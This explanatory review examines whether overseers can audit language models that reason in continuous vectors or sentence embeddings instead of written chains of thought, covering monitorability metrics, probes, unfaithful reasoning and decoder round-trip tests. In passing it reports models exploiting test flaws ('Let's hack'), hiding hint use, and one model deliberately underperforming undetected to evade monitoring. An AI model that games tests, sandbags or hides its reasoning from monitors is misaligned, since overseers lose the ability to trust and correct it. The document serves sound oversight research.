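# Monitoring reasoning carried out in continuous concept embeddings

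## What an overseer reads when a model thinks in words or in vectors

Most of the strongest current language models write out some working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This helps them solve harder problems and gives an overseer (a person or an automated tool that checks on the model) something to read. Latent reasoning models do some or all of this work in vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and that work leaves no text to read. In some of these models, each vector stands for a whole sentence or reasoning step and is called a concept embedding. Whether an overseer can still audit this kind of reasoning depends on what anyone can recover from the vectors. It also matters how well a written chain of thought let an overseer check the model in the first place.

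### One problem in words and in vectors

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, illustrate the difference with a school problem. John writes 20 pages a day. How long will he need to write 3 books of 400 pages each? A model that reasons in words writes 3 × 400 = 1200, then 1200 / 20 = 60, then the answer, 60.

Internally, the model works only with numbers. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer transforms the vectors and mixes in information from earlier positions in the text. The vector at one position after one layer is called a hidden state, and all these internal numbers are called activations. From the final layer's hidden state at the last position, the model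 computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one (the start of "1200", say) and adds it to the text. The process then repeats with that token as the newest input.

A latent reasoning model feeds its final hidden state straight back in as the next input, without first picking a word. It does this a few times before it returns to ordinary text. Each state fed back is called a continuous thought. On the problem about John, the only visible output is "The answer is 60". The continuous thoughts may well encode the figure 1200, but a reader can't see it.

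Sentence-space models add an encoder, which turns a sentence into a single vector of fixed size, and a decoder, which turns such a vector back into a sentence. For example, the encoder might compress "Three books of 400 pages make 1,200 pages" into one vector. The model would then predict the vector for the next step, and the decoder could write it out as "At 20 pages a day, this takes 60 days". The overseer can read these sentences, but they are translations of the vectors that the model computes with.

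### Why written reasoning is worth reading

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many other organisations, makes the standard case for reading chains of thought. It describes a chain-of-thought monitor as an automated system that reads a model's reasoning, along with other relevant information, and flags anything suspicious. The developer can then block the response, replace it with a safer action or investigate further. Models that exploit a flaw in a test have often written things like "Let's hack" in their reasoning, even though a misbehaving model might be expected to hide its intentions.

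Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why monitoring a chain of thought works. The first is propensity, meaning that models tend to reason out loud even where they don't have to. The second is necessity, which is the stronger reason because it follows from the architecture. In a Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, information flows up through the layers and forward from earlier tokens to later ones. It can get from a late layer back to an early one only through the text. Because the number of layers is fixed, the model can do only a limited number of steps in sequence before it has to write something down and read it back in. For a long enough calculation, the chain of thought therefore serves as working memory. Because models learn from human writing, they mostly use the words in that memory with their ordinary meanings.

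Developers usually reward a reasoning model for its final answer and put little direct pressure on the chain of thought, so the chain can contain things that training has taught the model to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to cheat.

Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that none of this is a guarantee. The steps a model has to write out might all look harmless while the incriminating part happens in the activations. Some dangerous actions may need hardly any reasoning. More capable models can also do more without writing anything. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) points out that a larger model uses more computation on each token, which leaves more room for reasoning inside the activations.

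Latent reasoning challenges the necessity argument because a continuous thought gives information a second route from the late layers to the early ones, so a long calculation need never pass through words. Korbak and colleagues list such architectures among the main threats to monitoring. Fortune (2026) later reported that OpenAI's use of looped Transformers in its commercial Astra model had alarmed safety experts, mainly because other companies might take the technique further.

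### The written baseline is imperfect

Written chains of thought sometimes misrepresent the computation behind a model's answer. Researchers call such traces unfaithful and have found many examples. It would therefore be a mistake to compare vectors with an ideal transcript of the model's reasoning.

Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers add a hint suggesting an answer to a question, check that the model switches to that answer, and then look for any mention of the hint in its reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews results in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9% across the models. The exact figures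 deserve some caution because Young also reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

Other failures occur without a hint. Barez and colleagues describe a model that miscalculates the long side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value, 13, to add up the perimeter without mentioning the correction, so the text doesn't show what produced the 13. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, found unfaithful reasoning in leading models on ordinary prompts. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) illustrates their method with a model that may answer "Yes" both to "Is X > Y?" and to "Is Y > X?".

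A model's account of its own method can be wrong even when its answer is right. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude adds 36 and 59. One internal path estimates the rough size of the sum while another works out the last digit. When asked how it got 95, Claude describes the standard method of carrying the 1. This is an explanation given after the answer, not a chain of thought, but it shows that a model can describe a plausible human method it didn't use.

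The problem persists in newer models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected. So a method for reading vectors could be imperfect and still work as well as reading a chain of thought, but that would not make it safe.

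### Legibility, faithfulness and monitorability

Legibility is whether a person or monitor can read a trace. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) scores it from 0 (gibberish) to 4 (easy to follow throughout). A confused or mistaken trace can still get full marks for legibility. The paper separately scores coverage, which is whether the trace contains all the steps a reader would need to reach the same answer. On hard problems that they had solved, five leading models averaged at least 97% of the maximum for legibility and 95% for coverage, a standard of readability that is lost when models reason in vectors.

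A trace is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Barez and colleagues break faithfulness into four conditions. The steps must make a difference to the conclusion, the conclusion must really depend on them, the trace must include every causally important factor, and the reasoning must follow proper standards such as logic. The last condition is debatable, and they concede that a model can itself reason badly. A faithful trace need not list every internal operation.

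Nobody can yet read a model's full computation as a line of reasoning, so researchers can't check faithfulness directly and use behaviour as a proxy. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), for example, a second model sees the first model's reasoning and answer on one question, then predicts the first model's answer to a slightly altered version. The reasoning is rated more faithful the more it improves those predictions.

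Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect a given property of a model's behaviour from what the monitor is allowed to see. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, stresses that this depends on the monitor as much as on the model. A perfectly faithful trace in French is useless to a monitor that can't read French. A trace also doesn't have to be complete to be monitorable. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that doesn't write out "2 × 2 = 4" during a long multiplication. The trace is not fully faithful, but any monitor that can supply the missing step can still follow it.

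The three would differ if, for example, the prompt about John also contained a leaked answer key and the model copied its answer from there.

- The key wrongly gives 80, and the model writes "3 × 400 = 1200, 1200 / 20 = 80". The trace is legible and unfaithful, since the division played no part in the answer. A monitor that can divide will still notice that something is off, so the copying is monitorable.
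- The key correctly gives 60, and the model writes out the flawless derivation. The trace is just as legible and just as unfaithful, but now the text offers no clue to the copying.
- The model writes a private shorthand in which "plum key" really does record that it took the answer from the key. The trace is faithful and no human can read it. A monitor trained on enough labelled samples might still learn to catch the copying.

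Reasoning in vectors is closest to the shorthand.

### How researchers score a monitor

To test a monitor, researchers need to know the right answer to questions like "did the hint influence the model?", but they can't see inside the model to check. Guan and colleagues infer the answer using three kinds of evaluation. Intervention evaluations change one thing in the input, observe whether the behaviour changes, and ask the monitor whether the input change was responsible. Process evaluations use problems with only a few valid solutions, so a correct answer shows which theorems the model must have used. Outcome-property evaluations use tasks where the result shows how the model behaved. For example, if the tests pass on an impossible coding task, the model has tampered with something.

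Interventions need some arithmetic, because a model might have picked the hinted answer anyway. Guan and colleagues take a question with four options. Without the hint the model guesses, and lands on the hinted option 25% of the time. With the hint, it follows the hint 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, which gives 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.85. The total effect of the hint is the difference between the two rates:

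TE = 0.85 − 0.25 = 0.60

A single run can't show whether the hint caused the answer. But across runs, at least 0.60 / 0.85, or about 71%, of the hinted answers must be due to the hint, so a good monitor should flag at least that share. A monitor that does so gets full marks for sensitivity, and one that flags fewer gets a proportional score. This threshold is lenient, because the true share in the example is 0.80 / 0.85, or about 94%.

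The overall score, g-mean², multiplies the true positive rate (how often the monitor flags the behaviour when it is present) by the true negative rate (how often it doesn't flag the behaviour when it is absent). A coin flip scores 0.25, and a monitor that flags everything scores 0. For interventions, the lenient sensitivity score replaces the first factor, and the second is the geometric mean of the true negative rates with and without the hint. Accuracy is simpler but unreliable for comparing models, because it changes with how often a model misbehaves.

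Guan and colleagues later found that monitorability had only appeared to fall during one training run. The model had mostly stopped showing the behaviour, so the metric was measuring chance fluctuations. They now use one part of the samples to decide whether an effect is real and another part to score the monitor.

On these tests, monitors that saw only the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only the model's actions and final answers, and longer chains were generally easier to monitor. Guan and colleagues treat the actions-only score as an estimate of how well monitoring would work without any written reasoning, so it is also the baseline that a method for reading vectors needs to beat.

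### Probes, and what an overseer can look at

Another kind of monitor is a probe, a small classifier trained to detect a property from a model's internal activations instead of its text. Researchers collect hidden states from many runs, label each run (used the hint, or didn't), and train the probe to score each run. They usually report the result as an AUROC, the chance that a random run with the property scores higher than a random run without it. With ten runs of each kind there are 100 possible pairs, and a probe that orders 84 of them correctly has an AUROC of 0.84. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. Unlike g-mean², AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold for raising an alarm.

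A probe's high AUROC doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes probes trained on DeepSeek-14B as it reread its own analyses of possible security flaws in code. The probes detected whether an analysis contained steps such as tracing the flow of data, with AUROCs between 0.84 and 0.98. But a classifier given only the text did about as well, so the probes may just have picked up what the model was reading. Disabling the direction that one probe relied on changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. This is some evidence, though not strong, that the model used the information.

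Monitoring still failed on the same task. A jury of three language models saw the code, the reasoning, the answer and the reference answer, and gave the analysis exactly the right grade 42% of the time. Always answering "correct" would have scored 53%. Li and colleagues also found the reverse. A monitor correctly judged whether a fake expert endorsement had swayed the model in all 22 cases, while seven attempts to locate the responsible mechanism failed. A rule that used only the final answer did equally well, so the monitor's success is not evidence of the reasoning trace's quality.

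For a latent reasoning model, an overseer has three things to look at:

- Decoded text. A verbalizer, meaning any tool that turns an internal vector into text, might be a trained decoder or a vocabulary projection, which lists the tokens that a hidden state lies closest to. People and ordinary monitors can read the result and may notice things they weren't looking for. The risk is that a decoder good at writing sensible sentences will write one whatever the vector contains.
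- The vectors themselves. A probe avoids translation errors, but someone has to choose the property in advance and supply labelled examples of it.
- The final answer, with the activations behind it. Every model produces these, however it reasons, which lets Ferreira and colleagues compare written and latent reasoning on equal terms. They arrive late, however, after the reasoning is over.

Decoded text is the closest replacement for a chain of thought. Claims about it tend to conflate whether a vector can be turned into text that preserves its content with whether an overseer can learn from that text what matters about the model's behaviour, such as where the answer really came from.

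## How models are built to reason in sentence embeddings

An overseer can read a vector as a sentence only if training has made the vector correspond to one. Some designs for latent reasoning penalise the model during training whenever its vector fails to decode to the right sentence. Others score only the text that comes afterwards, so the vectors can hold whatever helps the model produce that text.

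### The Large Concept Model

*Large Concept Models* (Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues at Meta, 2024) describes the Large Concept Model (LCM), which later sentence-space work usually takes as its starting point. The LCM builds on SONAR, a sentence-embedding space that Meta had already released. SONAR's encoder turns a sentence into a single vector of 1,024 numbers, and its decoder gets all its information about the sentence from that vector. SONAR's developers trained the encoder and decoder together to translate 200 languages into and out of English and to restore sentences that had been deliberately corrupted. This training favors vectors that capture a sentence's meaning more than its exact wording.

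Software first splits the LCM's input into sentences, breaking up very long ones, and SONAR encodes each as a vector. The LCM's Transformer then predicts one sentence vector after another until it produces one close to the vector for "End of text." SONAR's decoder can write out the predicted sentences in any language it supports.

Barrault and colleagues kept the encoder and decoder frozen while training the LCM. This helps an overseer, because training the LCM can't change what a sentence vector means. But this applies only to the finished sentence vectors. The hidden states that the Transformer uses to compute each one are as unconstrained as in any other language model.

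The simplest version, called the Base-LCM, learns by squared error. Its loss is the squared distance between the predicted vector, x̂, and the vector of the sentence that really came next, x:

loss = ‖x̂ − x‖²

The trouble is that many different sentences could come next. Suppose a story has reached "It started to rain", and that "She opened her umbrella" (vector a) and "The referee stopped the match" (vector b) are equally likely to follow. The expected loss is then:

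½‖x̂ − a‖² + ½‖x̂ − b‖² = ‖x̂ − (a + b)/2‖² + ¼‖a − b‖²

The model can't change the last term, so it minimizes the expected loss by predicting the midpoint between the two vectors. Predicting the vector of either real sentence would double that loss. With more candidates, the best prediction is their average, weighted by probability. That average may be far from the vector of any sensible sentence, but the decoder will still turn it into words.

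The results fit this explanation. On short stories, the Base-LCM's vectors were closer to the true next sentence than those of any other variant, but the advantage disappeared once SONAR had decoded and re-encoded them. Barrault and colleagues used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to measure how much the preceding text helped predict each decoded sentence. The Base-LCM scored 0.06 per token, and the best diffusion variant scored 1.14. On web pages the Base-LCM scored slightly below zero, so the preceding text did not help GPT-2 predict its sentences.

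### Choosing one sentence instead of the average

Diffusion, the technique behind many image generators, lets a model commit to one of several possible outputs. During training, Barrault and colleagues mix random noise into the vector of the real next sentence:

noisy vector = α · (real vector) + σ · (random noise)

The weights α and σ set how much of the sentence embedding remains in the noisy vector. The model takes this vector and the earlier sentences as input, and learns to predict the clean vector. To generate a sentence, it starts from pure noise and denoises it in about 40 small steps.

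Removing the noise in steps avoids averaging, even though the loss is still a squared error. At the start, the best guess is close to an average of the possible continuations. After a few steps, the partly cleaned vector lies nearer to some continuations than others, which narrows the choice for the next step, and the process tends to settle on one of them. A different random start can lead to a different sentence. Barrault and colleagues built a One-Tower version, which uses a single network to read the context and remove the noise, and a Two-Tower version, which uses a separate network for each task.

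The other solution is to quantize the vectors by replacing each one with a series of entries, one from each of 64 fixed lists of 8,192. The first entry roughly approximates the vector, and each later one corrects some of the remaining error. A model can then assign a probability to every entry in a list and pick one, much as an ordinary language model picks a token, although quantizing loses some of the sentence's content. A second quantized version predicts the remaining error as a vector and then looks up a nearby entry.

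Barrault and colleagues compared all these variants at about 1.6 billion parameters, after training them to write stories on request. On an automatic measure of coherence from 0 to 1, the Base-LCM scored 0.48, the quantized models 0.70 and 0.85, and the diffusion models 0.94 and 0.97. A token-level model of similar size scored 0.98. They then scaled the Two-Tower model up to 7 billion parameters and trained it on 2.7 trillion tokens of text, or about 142 billion sentences.

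Almost every vector that an LCM predicts represents a sentence of its output, so it has no separate sequence of reasoning steps to audit. The closest equivalent is in a small experiment where the model also predicted a "plan" vector at each paragraph break. It was trained to match the SONAR embedding of a short topic description written by another language model, so an overseer could in principle decode the plan before the paragraph appeared. Adding plans raised a coherence score from 2.74 to 2.82 out of 5.

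### Training on the decoded words

An LCM's loss measures distance between vectors and never looks at the decoded text. Dragunov, Rahmatullaev and colleagues (2025), in *SONAR-LLM*, keep the SONAR space but apply the loss to the words themselves. Their model predicts a vector for the next sentence, ê, and passes it to the frozen SONAR decoder. The decoder then assigns a probability to each token of the real sentence, given the vector and the correct tokens before it:

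loss = −Σₜ Σᵢ log p(token i of sentence t | êₜ, earlier tokens of sentence t)

The model is trained with cross-entropy, the standard loss for language models. If the next sentence should be "At 20 pages a day, this takes 60 days" and the decoder gives "60" a low probability, the loss goes up. The training algorithm then works backwards through the decoder to calculate how the predicted vector should change, and adjusts the model that predicted it, leaving the decoder unchanged.

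The averaging problem largely disappears. In the rain example, a useful vector makes the decoder divide its probability for the first word between "She" and "The". Once the decoder has written one of them, it can write the rest of the sentence. The model needs no noise or fixed lists, and it produces each vector in one step.

A SONAR-LLM vector has to make the decoder write the right sentence but, unlike an LCM vector, it doesn't have to match the encoder's vector for that sentence. Many vectors might decode to the same words, and the loss doesn't penalize whatever else they contain. The decoder can also predict some words from the ones before them, so the vector doesn't have to encode those words.

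### Sentence vectors for solving problems

In *Let's Predict Sentence by Sentence*, Hwang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) apply a similar loss to step-by-step problem solving. They build their own encoder and decoder from a pretrained GPT-2 instead of using SONAR's. The embedding is the encoder's hidden state at the last token it reads. They compare two kinds of embedding, which differ in what the encoder reads and what the decoder has to write.

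For a semantic embedding, the encoder reads one reasoning step, such as "3 × 400 = 1200", and the decoder has to reproduce it. For a contextual embedding, the encoder reads the question and any earlier steps, and the decoder has to write the next step. The contextual vector for "3 × 400 = 1200" therefore exists before the decoder writes that step. The vector has to contain whatever the decoder needs to write it, which could include traces of alternatives or information about the whole problem.

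Hwang and colleagues also test contextual embeddings with an added contrastive loss. The loss pulls each contextual embedding towards the semantic embedding of the correct step and away from those of other steps, which ties the contextual embedding more closely to one sentence.

A separate "latent model", also made from GPT-2, reads the question and the vectors so far and predicts the next vector. Its loss combines cross-entropy through the frozen decoder with a contrastive term that keeps the prediction close to the encoder's vector. There are then two ways to run it:

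- In Discretized mode, the decoder writes the predicted vector out as a sentence, the encoder turns that sentence back into a vector, and the model reads the new vector.
- In Continuous mode, the model reads its own predicted vector directly. Decoding the intermediate steps is optional.

The difference matters a great deal for oversight. In Discretized mode, the next step uses the same decoded sentence that the overseer reads, so anything in the predicted vector that doesn't affect that sentence is lost. Information has to pass through words, as in a written chain of thought. In Continuous mode, the next step uses the vector itself and can draw on parts of it that the decoder ignores.

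Continuous mode needs less computation. Hwang and colleagues give rough formulas for how computation scales in attention, the mechanism that mixes information between positions. For a solution with 5 steps of 20 tokens each, the formulas give 20² × 5² = 10,000 for a written chain of thought, 20² × 5 + 5² = 2,025 for Discretized mode, and 5² = 25 for Continuous mode. The total saving is much smaller because attention is only part of the computation. Across four tasks, written reasoning needed 1.4 to 2.6 times as much computation as Continuous mode.

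### Models that feed back hidden states

The other family of latent reasoning models has no sentence encoder. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced the standard example, Coconut (Chain of Continuous Thought). Coconut feeds the model's final hidden state back in as the next input, as described earlier for the problem about John.

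Coconut learns to do this in stages. At first, the model trains on full written solutions. Hao and colleagues then replace the written steps with continuous thoughts, one step at a time. For maths they use two thoughts per step, so training on John's problem would go roughly like this:

- Stage 0: the model writes "3 × 400 = 1200", "1200 / 20 = 60" and the answer.
- Stage 1: two continuous thoughts replace the first step. The model still writes "1200 / 20 = 60" and the answer.
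- Stage 2: four continuous thoughts replace both steps. The model writes only the answer.

The loss covers only the remaining text, so a thought has no target of its own and need not encode the step it replaced. Storing 1200 would help the model write "1200 / 20 = 60", but so would any other encoding that leads to the same text. Hao and colleagues see this freedom as a strength, since the model might find a better representation than human language. They also argue that one thought can hold several possible next steps at once, in which case no single sentence would translate it correctly.

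Written reasoning still shapes Coconut indirectly. When Hao and colleagues skipped the stages and trained on questions and answers alone, the model solved 14.4% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, compared with 34.1% when they used the stages.

Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, replace the stages with distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. Here the teacher and the student are the same network doing two tasks. As teacher, it learns to write out the reasoning and the answer. As student, it produces six continuous thoughts and then the answer. The total loss has three parts:

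L = α · L_teacher + β · L_student + γ · L_KD

The first two losses are ordinary cross-entropy on the text. The third, L_KD, measures the distance between the student's and teacher's hidden states, averaged over all layers, at one position, the colon in "The answer is:". By that point the teacher has processed the written reasoning, so its hidden state reflects what the reasoning contributed. The student is trained to reach a similar state using only its continuous thoughts. Shen and colleagues leave the last reasoning step out of the teacher's text because the teacher could otherwise copy the result ("60") from it, leaving the student little reasoning to imitate. GPT-2's accuracy on GSM8K was 43.7% with the full method, 31.7% with the last step left in and 24.5% without L_KD.

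In the original CODI paper, the loss that aligns hidden states applies only at the colon. It gives the thoughts a shared target but doesn't specify which thought should hold which step, or whether any of them should hold a step. Other papers sometimes make this supervision sound more detailed than it is. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), for example, describes it as aligning hidden states "at specific reasoning steps".

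Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SIM-CoT*, add that missing link, mainly because training was unstable without it. When they gave Coconut five continuous thoughts, its accuracy collapsed to 12.5%. The thoughts had become nearly identical, and most of them encoded numbers while losing operators such as plus and minus. SIM-CoT adds a second language model, an auxiliary decoder, which has to write out step k of the solution from the k-th thought, zₖ:

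L_step = −Σₖ Σᵢ log p(token i of step k | zₖ, earlier tokens of step k)

Training minimizes a weighted sum of L_step and the usual loss on the answer. L_step has the same form as the loss in SONAR-LLM. The decoder receives only the thought, not the question, so it can't produce the step by solving the problem itself.

An overseer still faces two problems. First, the decoder trains along with the model, so the two can settle on any code the decoder can read. The overseer would therefore need to keep the decoder, which the developer normally discards after training. Second, and more importantly, L_step makes the written step recoverable from the thought, but nothing makes the answer depend on the same part of the vector. The model could keep a readable copy of the step for the decoder and compute the answer from something else.

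### How tight is the tie to language?

The table orders the designs from the tightest tie to the loosest.

| Design | What training ties the vector to | What remains free |
|---|---|---|
| Hwang and colleagues, Discretized | The correct next step, through a frozen decoder. At run time the model reads back its own decoded sentence. | Only what the choice of words can carry |
| Hwang and colleagues, Continuous | The same, without decoding between steps | Anything in the vector that the decoder ignores |
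| SONAR-LLM | The words of the real next sentence, through SONAR's frozen decoder | Anything the decoder ignores or can guess |
| LCM, diffusion and quantized | The SONAR vector of the real next sentence | Prediction errors that the decoder smooths over |
| LCM, squared error | In effect, the average vector of the plausible next sentences | Blends that match no real sentence |
| SIM-CoT | The matching written step, through a decoder trained alongside the model | The code itself, and anything the decoder ignores |
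| CODI | The teacher's hidden states at one token before the answer | The content and order of the thoughts |
| Coconut | Only the text that follows | Everything that still leads to the right text |

The middle of this ranking is debatable. LCM training specifies the whole vector, while SONAR-LLM training specifies only the text decoded from it. A reader worried about hidden content could therefore reasonably rank the LCM higher, but one more worried about misleading translations would prefer SONAR-LLM, because its training constrains the words an overseer will read.

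### Performance against token-level models

Developers are unlikely to adopt a readable design if it performs much worse than the alternatives. So far, sentence-space models match token-level models on some short tasks but perform worse when writing at length.

Barrault and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter LCM mainly on summarising. On short news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, it scored 36.5 on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a human summary, against 35.0 for Llama 3.1 8B, a token-level model. But one classifier rated the LCM's sentences as less fluent (0.77 against 0.97), and another gave its summaries a lower score for covering the main ideas (0.46 against 0.69). Barrault and colleagues suspect that such classifiers are biased towards the style of ordinary language models, and the human summaries did score lower on fluency than Llama's. But on documents of about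 5,000 words, the LCM was also well behind on word overlap (26.9 against 37.7 for the shortest summaries), which that bias wouldn't explain. The LCM's clearest strength was that it could summarise text in dozens of languages after training only on English, because SONAR had already mapped those languages into the same space.

SONAR-LLM did better than the LCM in a direct comparison, though with much smaller models. Dragunov and colleagues trained models of up to 900 million parameters on simple children's stories and asked GPT-4o to score the results out of 10. For coherence, the token-level model scored 8.1, SONAR-LLM 6.0, the diffusion LCM 2.9 and the squared-error LCM 1.3. When writing only the next sentence, SONAR-LLM matched the token-level model's ROUGE-L score of 39.4. It was weaker on exact figures, but improved on them when the researchers trained the decoder as well.

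None of these tests involves much multi-step reasoning, but GSM8K does, and four of the papers report GPT-2 results on it. The baselines were trained separately for each paper, so the fairest comparison is within a row.

| Design | Accuracy | Same model with written reasoning | Same model with no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut (Hao and colleagues) | 34.1% | 42.9% | 16.5% |
| Contextual embeddings, Continuous mode (Hwang and colleagues) | 38.3% | 43.4% | 18.7% |
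| CODI (Shen and colleagues) | 43.7% | 44.1% | 19.1% |
| Coconut with SIM-CoT (Wei and colleagues) | 44.8% | 42.7% | 19.1% |

Latent reasoning clearly helps, and the best methods perform about as well as written reasoning at this size. They fall behind with larger models. On Llama 3.1 8B, Wei and colleagues report 64.1% for CODI with SIM-CoT and 71.7% for written reasoning. Hwang and colleagues also found larger models harder to adapt, possibly because their training has tied them more strongly to working with tokens. The written steps in the CODI and SIM-CoT training data were mostly equations with the explanatory words removed, which makes them very different from the chains of thought that leading models produce.

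Coconut's most impressive result was on ProsQA, a logic puzzle about finding a path through a network of invented categories, where it scored 97.0%, compared with 77.5% for written reasoning. But Hao and colleagues got 96.6% when they replaced the continuous thoughts with a fixed "pause" token, and 95.5% when they removed the thoughts and kept the staged training. Most of the gain on this task therefore seems to come from the staged training, not from anything stored in the continuous thoughts.

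It isn't clear that tying vectors more closely to language lowers accuracy. SIM-CoT's step-by-step supervision raised Coconut's score on GSM8K from 36.6% to 44.8% in Wei and colleagues' own runs. Hwang and colleagues' results are more mixed. In Continuous mode, semantic embeddings, which stay closest to the text, scored only 30.8% on Blocksworld, a planning task about stacking blocks, while contextual embeddings with the contrastive loss scored 80.8% and written reasoning scored 84.3%. The contrastive loss, which ties each vector to one sentence, raised the contextual embeddings' score by about 10 points on Blocksworld but lowered it by 11 points on ProsQA. Hwang and colleagues suggest that keeping track of several possibilities at once helps a model on ProsQA. If so, the tie to language lowers accuracy most on problems where a vector can do something that a sentence can't.

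### Successors in 2026

Meta has since rebuilt the embedding space. In *Omnilingual SONAR* (2026), Janeiro, Huguet Cabot and colleagues extend it to more than 4,200 language varieties and add computer code and mathematical expressions, which matter for reasoning. They also train Spectrum, a language model that reads sequences of these sentence embeddings. Although they trained it only on English text, it scored 61% on a multilingual reading-comprehension test, ahead of the token-level Llama 3.2 3B. This shows that a model can use sentence vectors well as input, but it is weaker evidence that a model can reason by predicting them.

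Other recent designs partly tie hidden-state reasoning to language. *CoLT* (2026), which handles images as well as text, splits the written reasoning into equal stretches and trains each latent thought to represent one stretch. Like the LCM work, *AURAL* (2026), a method for speech models, objects to squared error because a single predicted vector can't represent several valid next steps. It predicts several latent states together and adds a "soft language anchor", because latent states can otherwise drift far from anything the model's language output can use. Both designs, like SIM-CoT, are at least partly meant to improve performance, so readability may come as a by-product of methods that developers want anyway.

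*Hierarchical Latent Prediction for Language Models* (2026) trains a model to predict latent vectors as an extra task that improves its internal representations, but the model still generates ordinary tokens when in use. An overseer could still read its written chain of thought.

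## Round-trip tests: how much of a sentence survives in its vector

Decoded text is only useful to an overseer if it matches what the vector represents. The simplest check is a round trip. Researchers encode a sentence, decode the vector and compare the result with the original sentence, or they decode a vector, encode the resulting text and measure how far the new vector is from the original. The test is easier when it starts from a real sentence, because the decoder was trained on vectors of that kind. A vector that a model predicts may not correspond to any sentence.

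### Encoding a sentence and decoding it again

*SONAR* (Duquenne, Schwenk and Sagot, 2023) introduced the embedding space that the LCM uses. One of its examples is a long sentence about a diabetes researcher. The decoded version keeps the researcher's name, university and city. It replaces "cautioned" with "warned", "chair" with "chairman" and "early days" with "early stages", but none of these changes would matter to an overseer.

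The usual score for such comparisons is BLEU, which counts how many runs of one to four words two texts share. Identical texts score 100. Barrault and colleagues measured SONAR's BLEU scores on four collections of text, using both the original decoder and one they had fine-tuned on English with random noise added to the vectors.

| Text | Original decoder | Fine-tuned decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Flores (sentences for testing translation) | 79.5 | 88.0 |
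| CNN and Daily Mail news | 75.9 | 87.6 |
| Gutenberg books | 70.5 | 85.6 |
| C4 web pages | 75.7 | 87.5 |

Both columns used the same encoder, so the vectors were identical. Either the vectors already held details that the original decoder failed to use, or the new decoder was better at predicting likely English. Duquenne and colleagues warn about the second possibility, because a decoder can restore information using what it has learned about language. For example, a decoder that has just written "Halifax" needs little information from the vector to add "Nova Scotia". A high score therefore shows that the vector and the decoder can recover the sentence together, but not that the vector alone contains it.

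BLEU also treats all words alike. Take a 20-word sentence that comes back with one wrong word in the middle. It shares 19 of 20 single words with the original, 17 of 19 pairs, 15 of 18 triples and 13 of 17 runs of four. BLEU is the geometric mean of these fractions:

(0.950 × 0.895 × 0.833 × 0.765)^(1/4) ≈ 0.86

That is a score of 86, about what the fine-tuned decoder achieves. The wrong word could be a near-synonym, such as "warned" for "cautioned", or the amount of a payment.

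SONAR's scores are much lower outside English. Duquenne and colleagues report an average of 32.4 over 200 languages, or 41.7 after they fine-tuned the decoder in a different way. A version trained to copy its input as well as translate it scored 94.6, so the vector's size isn't the obstacle. But compared with training on translation alone, adding copying reduced translation into English from 33.2 to 17.6 BLEU. It also raised the encoder's error rate from 19.6% to 65.7% when matching a sentence to its English translation among near-copies with altered names, numbers or causes. Duquenne and colleagues settled on adding a small amount of training on a harder task, restoring corrupted sentences. So a developer could build a space that preserves wording much better, but would probably lose some of the sharing between languages that was the LCM's clearest strength.

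### Length and exact wording

BLEU can be high even when few texts are reproduced exactly. In *ReconSpan*, Li (2026) compared SONAR with Li's own autoencoder (an encoder and decoder pair), trained only for reconstruction, on one passage from each of 500 Wikipedia articles. Both use vectors of 1,024 numbers.

| Length in tokens | SONAR: exact copies | SONAR: BLEU | Li's autoencoder: exact copies | Li's autoencoder: BLEU |
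|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14.6% | 70.3 | 70.0% | 87.9 |
| 16 | 6.6% | 72.2 | 45.2% | 84.4 |
| 32 | 0.8% | 66.8 | 2.2% | 56.3 |
| 64 | 0% | 45.4 | 0% | 28.1 |
| 128 | 0% | 16.7 | 0% | 16.0 |

SONAR seldom reproduced even eight tokens exactly, although most of the words survived up to about 32 tokens. Li cut the text by length, so many samples presumably start or stop mid-sentence, which makes them a harder test than whole sentences. Still, the overlap for short texts is consistent with *SPARTA* (2025), which uses SONAR to paraphrase queries about images and reports a BLEU of 72. The drop at 64 tokens also fits Barrault and colleagues' finding that reconstruction gets clearly worse beyond about 250 characters, which is why they split long sentences before encoding them.

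Hwang and colleagues got far better results with their own encoder and decoder. Each of their semantic embeddings stores one reasoning step, and the decoder reproduced that step word for word in 98.5% of cases on GSM8K (maths problems) and CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge), and in 100% on ProsQA and Blocksworld.

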